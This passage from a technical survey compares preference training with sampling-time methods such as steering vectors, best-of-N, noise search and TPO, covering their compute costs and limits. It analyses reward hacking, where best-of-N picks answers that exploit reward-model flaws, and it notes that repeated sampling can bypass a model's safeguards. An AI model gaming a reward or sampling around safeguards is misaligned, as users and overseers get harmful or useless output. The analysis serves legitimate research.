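In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that staying close to the frozen reference model is counterproductive when the desired behaviour is unusual. For example, that model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), uses 72 preference pairs per concept. In each pair, the preferred answer mentions the concept and the rejected one is an ordinary answer.

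With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer, the first part of the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$, where

$$\Delta^+=\frac{b}{|y_w|}\log\pi_v(y_w\mid c)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_v(y_l\mid c),$$

$$b=\max\{1,\;\log\pi_0(y_l\mid c)-\log\pi_0(y_w\mid c)\}.$$

The second part removes the vector's direction from the activations and swaps the winner and loser, so the model learns to avoid the concept when that direction is missing. Training also varies the vector's strength at random.

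The frozen model still determines the weight $b$. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens, and the frozen model gives the winner a log-probability of −150 and the loser −90. Then $b=60$, and the winner's average log-probability counts 60 times as much as the loser's, so minimising the first part of the loss is close to ordinary training on the winner.

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must include a given concept in its answers. A judge model rates each answer for presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

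| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Vector, ordinary training on winners | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

RePS is far better than BiPO at this task, though BiPO was designed to change attitudes, not to insert unrelated topics. RePS's lead over ordinary training nearly disappears on the 12-billion-parameter model. A written instruction, which needs no training, does better than any trained control on every model except the smallest. Instructions are also better at suppressing a concept.

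### Damage to other abilities

Strong steering can damage unrelated skills. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on a short arithmetic test while the model was also supposed to include a concept in its answers. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 97.0 per cent of the problems without steering, 93.4 per cent with an instruction in the prompt, and 6.9 per cent with a preference-trained vector acting on every token. Cao and colleagues found almost no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but they used milder persona vectors at normal strength.

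Bao and colleagues reduced the damage by adding the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Accuracy rose to 79.2 per cent, still well below the unsteered model's. On AxBench, the same model scored 1.102 with this vector and 1.060 with an instruction, a rare case in which steering scored higher. Bao and colleagues also train the strength together with the vector, whereas RePS requires a search for the best strength, which can take hundreds of test answers per vector.

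### One control for every output

The main advantage of learned settings and steering vectors over a separate search for each output is speed. D2PO's settings add no steps to a seven-step image, whereas MIRA-DPO runs the full sampler 100 times for one image. A steering vector adds one simple operation per token at a single layer. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff for diffusion models as amortising test-time compute, which means doing the computation once and reusing the result for later outputs. A shared control also applies the same rule to every input, so a developer can test it before release.

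A learned control that is shared across prompts can't adapt to a single case. Suppose half of all prompts look best with a guidance strength of 5 and the other half with 9, and that quality falls with the squared distance from the best value. The best shared setting is 7, which is not the best value for any prompt. A search for each image could find 5 or 9. D2PO also can't detect when a particular image has gone wrong, because it makes no comparisons after training.

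Adapting to a new preference usually requires new pairs and another training run, whereas best-of-N or TPO requires only a different judge. Choosing a layer can add to the work. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports training 32 BiPO vectors for one trait across two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a range of layers.

Users can combine existing vectors, but the effects may interact. When Cao and colleagues added a wealth-seeking vector to the power-seeking one, the power-seeking rating rose from 2.38 to 2.67. Such interactions would complicate steering toward a personal writing style, which often involves several traits. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) studies such traits, including a formal tone and rhetorical questions, in emails and summaries.

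### Whether this is optimisation at sampling time

Some researchers would not describe these methods as optimisation at sampling time, because the optimisation ends before the user's prompt arrives. D2PO, BiPO and RePS all run gradient descent on a training set, then apply the result unchanged during sampling.

The objection that these methods are a form of fine-tuning is strongest for steering vectors. Wu and colleagues compare them to BitFit, a fine-tuning method that changes only a model's bias terms, the constants added inside its layers. If a steering vector is applied to every token, a developer could, in many models, store it as an extra bias term and get the same outputs. LoRA also leaves the original weights frozen, yet it is usually called fine-tuning. By that standard, BiPO is DPO with very few trainable parameters.

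D2PO is further from fine-tuning because it produces a list of settings that a user could type into an ordinary sampler. It keeps the model frozen but still needs a training run, so it is not training-free.

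## What the methods lose compared with training

Eight approaches apply preferences without changing the generator's weights, and each departs from DPO's target in its own way.

| Approach | What varies | Use of the preference pair | Derivatives needed | Separately tuned model | Main gap from DPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of comparisons | Which output the chain holds | Accept or reject a new output | None | No | Disappears only after enough comparisons with a Bradley–Terry judge |
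| DNO and Demon | Noise | Favour the noise behind the better image | DNO: the sampler's. Demon: none | No | They seek a high reward and have no β |
| MIRA-DPO | Noise | Decide which noise gets which update | The sampler's | No | The surrogate does not measure the log-ratio |
| TTPO | Path of the diffusion sampler | Attract the image to the winner and repel it from the loser | Only those of simple image distances | No | Image distances replace log-probabilities |
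| RLG and CGG | Score at each step | Train another model beforehand | None | Yes | Combining noisy distributions differs from adding noise to the combination |
| Decoding with an implicit reward | Token probabilities | Train a smaller model beforehand | None | Yes | The rule normalises at every token, not once per answer |
| TPO | Text in the context | Prompt a written criticism | None | No | No β and no penalty on drift |
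| D2PO and BiPO | Sampler settings or a steering vector | Train the control beforehand | Those of the sampler or model, in training only | No | D2PO uses a substitute distribution, and one BiPO vector can produce few distributions |

All eight methods can work with a black-box reward. The loss from not training depends less on the distance from the target than on how far the frozen model's outputs can shift, how uniform the results are, and how many outputs share the compute.

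### Selection cannot reach far

For best-of-N, it is easy to calculate how far the outputs can move. Let $u$ be the share of the frozen model's outputs that have no higher reward than the chosen one. For a single random output, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If every individual output is very improbable, the KL divergence from the frozen model is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

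which is about 2.93 for N = 50. Many papers treated this formula as exact in all cases, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$, because best-of-N can do no more than return the better one every time.

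The bound on divergence grows with the logarithm of N, so reaching a divergence of 10 takes at least about 60,000 candidates per prompt. A trained model can diverge that much and still produce each output in one attempt. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting after each block of text, instead of once at the end, generally gives similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many candidates.

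Selection compares well with training when the desired change is modest. Beirami and colleagues cite experiments in which best-of-N achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. They also show that, when the reward used for selection also decides the winner, best-of-N beats a single ordinary output at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 98 per cent for N = 50.

Best-of-N has more trouble with rare outputs. An output with a probability of 0.001 has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in 50 draws. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains a similar problem with methods that select among partly finished images. When few sampling paths lead to a high reward, most candidates are already on poor paths before the first selection, and a handful end up with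 nearly all the weight. Noise optimisation and guidance don't rely on drawing a rare output by chance, but they can push the frozen network into regions where neither its output nor the judge's rating is reliable.

Training and sampling start from the same model, and DPO's target also gives little probability to an output that the reference model almost never produces, unless its reward is very high relative to β. But training can generalise from a rare success on one prompt to many others, whereas a sampler has to find each success again. Training can also learn from preferred answers that a person or a stronger model wrote, including ones that the frozen model would almost never write.

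### A flawed reward makes rare outputs risky

More candidates can't always make up for a flawed reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a user who can sample from the frozen model, see the probability of each output and get an imperfect rating for it. They compare the result with some better distribution $\pi^*$, using its coverage

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

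A lower $C$ means better coverage. In the three-output example, $C$ is about 1.8 for DPO's target and 10 for always returning output C. If $\pi^*$ consists of the best thousandth of the frozen model's outputs, $C$ is 1,000.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the ratings on the frozen model's own outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method, there are cases where the average true reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at least

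$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a typical error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.05 for $C=100$ and about 0.16 for $C=1{,}000$. Extra samples can't remove the loss, because an error that is small on average may be large on the rare outputs that matter. Coverage plays a similar role in the theory of training on a fixed set of preferences, so training has the same problem unless its data include better examples of those outputs.

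Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. Apart from constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on its loss is $C/N+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good one, and the second rises because rating errors are more likely to decide the winner. Even with the best N, the loss can shrink only as fast as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 for a method whose loss shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

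Rejection sampling draws exactly from DPO's target by accepting each candidate with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, this takes about $\exp(R/\beta)$ draws in unfavourable cases, or about 22,000 when $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Huang and colleagues note that the target can be a poor choice when the ratings are wrong, whatever the value of $\beta$. This problem applies equally to a model trained to match that target.

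Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, increases an output's probability linearly with its rating instead of exponentially. It accepts candidates with probability proportional to $\max\{0,(r-\lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the average weight equal to 1. In the three-output example with β = 1, $\lambda$ is −0.5, and A, B and C get probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Output C has the highest rating but gets less than the 0.34 it has in DPO's target, which limits the damage if that rating is wrong.

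The method helped most with weak reward models. Huang and colleagues tested it on grade-school mathematics with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and 8,192 candidates. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the frozen model. Their method raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and their method raised it by 12.4 per cent. The comparison gives their method an advantage, because they tuned its β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

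### Reward hacking at sampling time

Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top rating despite being useless. Best-of-50 returns such an answer about 5 per cent of the time, best-of-1,000 63 per cent of the time and best-of-5,000 over 99 per cent of the time. A small N makes these answers unlikely to be sampled, just as it does rare good answers.

Ordinary rating errors are less harmful. Suppose each rating is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of 50 outputs then has a rating about 3.2 above average, and about half of that is true quality. The rating exaggerates the gain (the winner's curse), but the true quality of the chosen output still rises with N. It falls only if the highest ratings go disproportionately to bad outputs.

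Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the average true reward under best-of-N can change direction at most once as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call reward hacking inevitable, although their theorem allows the true reward to keep rising. The result is useful in practice because there is at most one turning point to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using a sample of outputs with both measured and true rewards, so someone must first obtain trustworthy ratings for that sample.

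Khalaf and colleagues also bring best-of-N closer to DPO's target by drawing a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson-distributed number, and returning the best. If rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence from the frozen model exceeds that of the target with the same average reward by at most 0.007. For other reward distributions, this bound applies after replacing each reward with its rank among the frozen model's outputs, which changes the target.

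How serious these problems look also depends on how error is measured. Multiplying every rating by ten doesn't change which candidate best-of-N returns, but it changes Huang and colleagues' squared error. Sriraman and Block, who defend best-of-N by its win rate, instead measure how often the reward model and the true reward rank two ordinary outputs differently. By win rate, Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse than the best-of-N variant Sriraman and Block propose. This variant limits how much probability can move to outputs the frozen model rarely produces, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

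Training carries the same risk. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how much is lost by optimising an imperfect reward. The result applies to models that reach the optimum by any method. The paper also explains why combining several reward models helps. Averaging their ratings reduces errors that differ between the models but leaves the errors they share. Sampling-time methods are easier to correct, because a user who finds a flaw can lower N or replace the judge immediately, whereas the developer of a trained model has to retrain it or restore the old weights.

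### Consistency between seeds, prompts and users

For a fixed prompt, selection makes outputs more uniform in the reward used to select them, though they can still differ in anything the reward doesn't measure. The standard deviation of $u$ is 0.29 for one random output and 0.02 for the best of 50.

A frozen model's images can vary widely with the noise vector. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) generated images from 32 noise vectors for prompts that explicitly asked for properties such as "dark" or "saturated", and the named property still varied widely. It also fed the same vectors to two image generators and ranked each generator's images by eight statistics, such as brightness. The average absolute correlation between the two generators' rankings was 0.07. A user who saves a good noise vector can reproduce the image with the same model and a deterministic sampler, but can't expect the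 vector to work in another generator. These measurements describe frozen models without preference optimisation, so they don't show how much a preference method reduces the variation.

Zhai and colleagues repeated MIRA's main comparisons with five seeds, and the standard errors of the win rates ranged from about 1 to 10 percentage points. These errors measure how stable the average result is, but not whether images from different seeds share a style. More similarity between images isn't always better. Wang and colleagues warn that training can reduce the diversity of outputs, in the worst case to a few repeated types.

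Methods that run a separate search for each prompt may answer similar prompts less consistently than a trained model, which applies the same weights to every request. TPO's criticism might lead to more dialogue for "a bedtime story about a fox" but a shorter text for "a fox story for bedtime". A company that wants the same tone across thousands of answers would notice the difference, but average benchmark scores for TPO, QAlign and LLMdoctor don't measure it. To test for it, researchers could give paraphrased prompts to a trained model and to a sampling method, then ask judges how closely each one's answers agree. Training doesn't guarantee consistency, since a trained model's answers can also change with the wording. Steering vectors and D2PO's settings remove one source of variation because they apply the same control to every prompt.

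Training stores preferences in the weights, so everyone who runs the tuned model gets them. With a sampling-time method, anyone who runs the frozen model without the procedure gets the original behaviour. A company that hosts the model can apply the procedure to every request, but one that publishes the weights can only recommend it. However, users can also remove learned preferences from a published model by training it further.

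This matters for safety because users can also search through a model's outputs. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-N to bypass a model's safeguards. If a frozen model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, a user with the weights has about a 95 per cent chance of getting one in 3,000 attempts. Training that cuts the probability to one in a million reduces this chance to 0.3 per cent. A filter that runs only on the company's servers doesn't reduce it, because the user can run the model without the filter.

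### When training becomes cheaper

Zhai and colleagues report that MIRA takes 5 minutes per image on one A100 GPU, while the frozen model takes 0.04 minutes. Training Diffusion-DPO takes 2 hours. If the tuned model generates images as fast as the frozen one, the break-even point is

$$\frac{120}{5-0.04}\approx 24\text{ images}.$$

The same calculation gives higher numbers for DDPO and for D3PO, another adaptation of DPO to diffusion models. Best-of-50 takes 1.64 minutes per image.

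| Trained method | Training time | Break-even against MIRA | Break-even against best-of-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 2 hours | 24 images | 75 images |
| DDPO | 12 hours | 145 images | 450 images |
| D3PO | 24 hours | 290 images | 900 images |

These numbers are rough. Zhai and colleagues give no generation times for the tuned models and don't specify how many GPUs the training times assume. With eight GPUs, two hours of training would use 16 GPU-hours, enough for MIRA to generate about 194 images. Collecting preference pairs and repeating failed training runs would raise the break-even point further. The 5-minute figure is for MIRA with a differentiable reward, but MIRA-DPO may take about twice as long, which would lower the break-even point to about 12 images. The calculation also assumes that both approaches produce equally good images.

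When each search takes less compute, sampling can produce more images before training would have taken less compute overall. In Kim and Lee's method, a fast one-step version of the generator previews 64 noise samples, and the full model renders only the best eight. With FLUX, this takes 464 network evaluations, compared with 3,200 for rendering all 64 images. The preview works for simple statistics such as brightness, and to some extent for JPEG file size. It barely predicts aesthetic ratings or how well the image matches the prompt, so a search for images that people prefer would still need to render every candidate in full.

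For language models, TPO's published estimates put the break-even point at about 7,800 prompts. A general calculation for best-of-N needs no timings. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. In DPO training, each token takes about eight: two for the forward pass, four for the backward pass and two for the reference model. With $M$ pairs, one pass through the data and answers of equal length, training takes as much computation as the extra answers for

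$$\frac{8M}{N-1}$$

prompts. For 60,000 pairs and N = 16, that is 32,000 prompts. With the 1,024 answers per question in QAlign's main test, it falls to about 470, or about 940 if each new answer rewrites only half of the old one.

This calculation leaves out the compute needed to rate answers and produce pairs. If the model writes five candidate answers for each pair, the factor of 8 becomes 13. Text generation also tends to use a GPU less efficiently than training, so the break-even point may come sooner when measured in hours or money. Still, the order of magnitude explains why a popular chatbot would be trained even if sampling gave equally good answers.

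### What direct comparisons show

Zhai and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare trained and sampling-time methods with the frozen model. The table gives each method's percentage of wins.

| Method | Weights change? | Aesthetic | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Yes | 51.1 | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Yes | 48.9 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| D3PO | Yes | 53.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Best-of-50 | No | 55.6 | 75.6 | 61.1 |
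| DNO | No | 42.2 | 75.6 | 66.7 |
| MIRA | No | 60.0 | 91.1 | 88.9 |

With 45 prompts, the margin of error around an even split is about 15 percentage points, so no aesthetic result clearly differs from a tie. MIRA's advantage on brightness and darkness is more convincing, as it beat DDPO in 73 and 83 per cent of direct comparisons over five seeds. But MIRA had the reward's gradient for every image, while DDPO learns from reward values and Diffusion-DPO from pairs. Because the methods had unequal information and computation, the test can't show whether changing the weights caused the difference.

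Training didn't always keep images closer to their prompts than sampling-time methods did. After optimisation for the aesthetic rating, the sampling-time methods MIRA and DNO scored 26.0 and 23.0 on CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a text. The training methods Diffusion-DPO, DDPO and D3PO scored 25.3, 24.9 and 23.3.

TPO scored higher than DPO with the same reward model, but it had 15 attempts per prompt and the DPO model had one. QAlign roughly matched DPO in Faria and Smith's test, which was much better controlled because both methods had the same preference data and number of answers. Training added to the DPO model's total compute, but a user could stop after one answer from that model, whereas QAlign needs a long chain of samples. Together, these tests suggest that sampling can match DPO for language models when the user can generate many answers per prompt, but they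 do not show that it can with one or two.

### Training on the results of a search

A developer can run a search and then train the model to reproduce its results in one attempt. For best-of-N, this takes three steps.

1. Draw N answers to each of many prompts.
2. Keep the answer with the highest reward for each prompt.
3. Train the model to make the selected answers more probable.

With enough data and a flexible network, the trained model would approach the best-of-N distribution. Beirami and colleagues list several projects that distil best-of-N this way, and note that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned it on best-of-N answers.

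Training on an answer takes about as much computation as generating three. Selecting answers for $M$ training prompts and training on them once therefore takes about as much as generating $M(N+3)$ answers. Each later prompt then saves $N-1$ generated answers. With 10,000 training prompts and $N = 50$, the savings equal the initial computation after about 10,800 later prompts. For large $N$, the number of later prompts needed is roughly the number of training prompts.

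Wang and colleagues note that this approach also works for diffusion models, where the student can imitate whole sampling paths. They add that it depends on the quality of the search. If the search exploits a flaw in the reward, the student learns to exploit it too. The student can also miss successes that appear in only a few training examples.

Training can also be limited to a guide for the search. Wang and colleagues keep the generator frozen and learn a function that predicts which noisy images or unfinished texts are likely to lead to a high reward. The ideal function is the same $h$ that DOIT estimates again for every image. Their method alternates between sampling with the current function and training an improved one on the results, and it limits the size of each update. For both text and images, they report better scores on the main objectives than other sampling-time methods with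 the same inference budget.

Sampling-time methods can also add to the gains from training. TPO improved the scores of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already had preference training. A developer could train a model on the broad preferences that all users share and use a search at sampling time for the rest.

### Where sampling has the advantage

The break-even point applies to each preference separately. Suppose a designer needs eight images in each of ten styles. At 5 minutes per image, a noise search takes less than 7 hours, while ten 2-hour training runs take 20 hours. At 30 images per style, the search takes 25 hours and training is faster. A preference that changes every week may never be used for enough images to make training faster.

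For a single user, the number of comparisons is often the tighter constraint. Twenty choices are probably too few to train a large model without also fitting it to accidental features of those examples. The user can instead pick the best of four drafts, which takes effect immediately and leaves the model unchanged. However, earlier choices don't affect the next request unless the user saves them and includes them in the prompt.

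A sampling procedure can also remain useful after the model it was designed for is replaced. A tuned model's weight changes generally don't transfer to a new model with a different architecture, but best-of-N or TPO can run on the new model right away. *DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) aims for similar portability with a trained module that revises a language model's output at the sentence level. The module works with various base models, including Llama-3-70B, so developers don't have to train a new one for each model.

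Users who can reach a model only through a company's interface may have to use sampling-time methods instead of training. Best-of-N, a chain of comparisons and TPO still work if the interface returns only text. If it returns only finished pictures, users can choose among the results and change the prompt.
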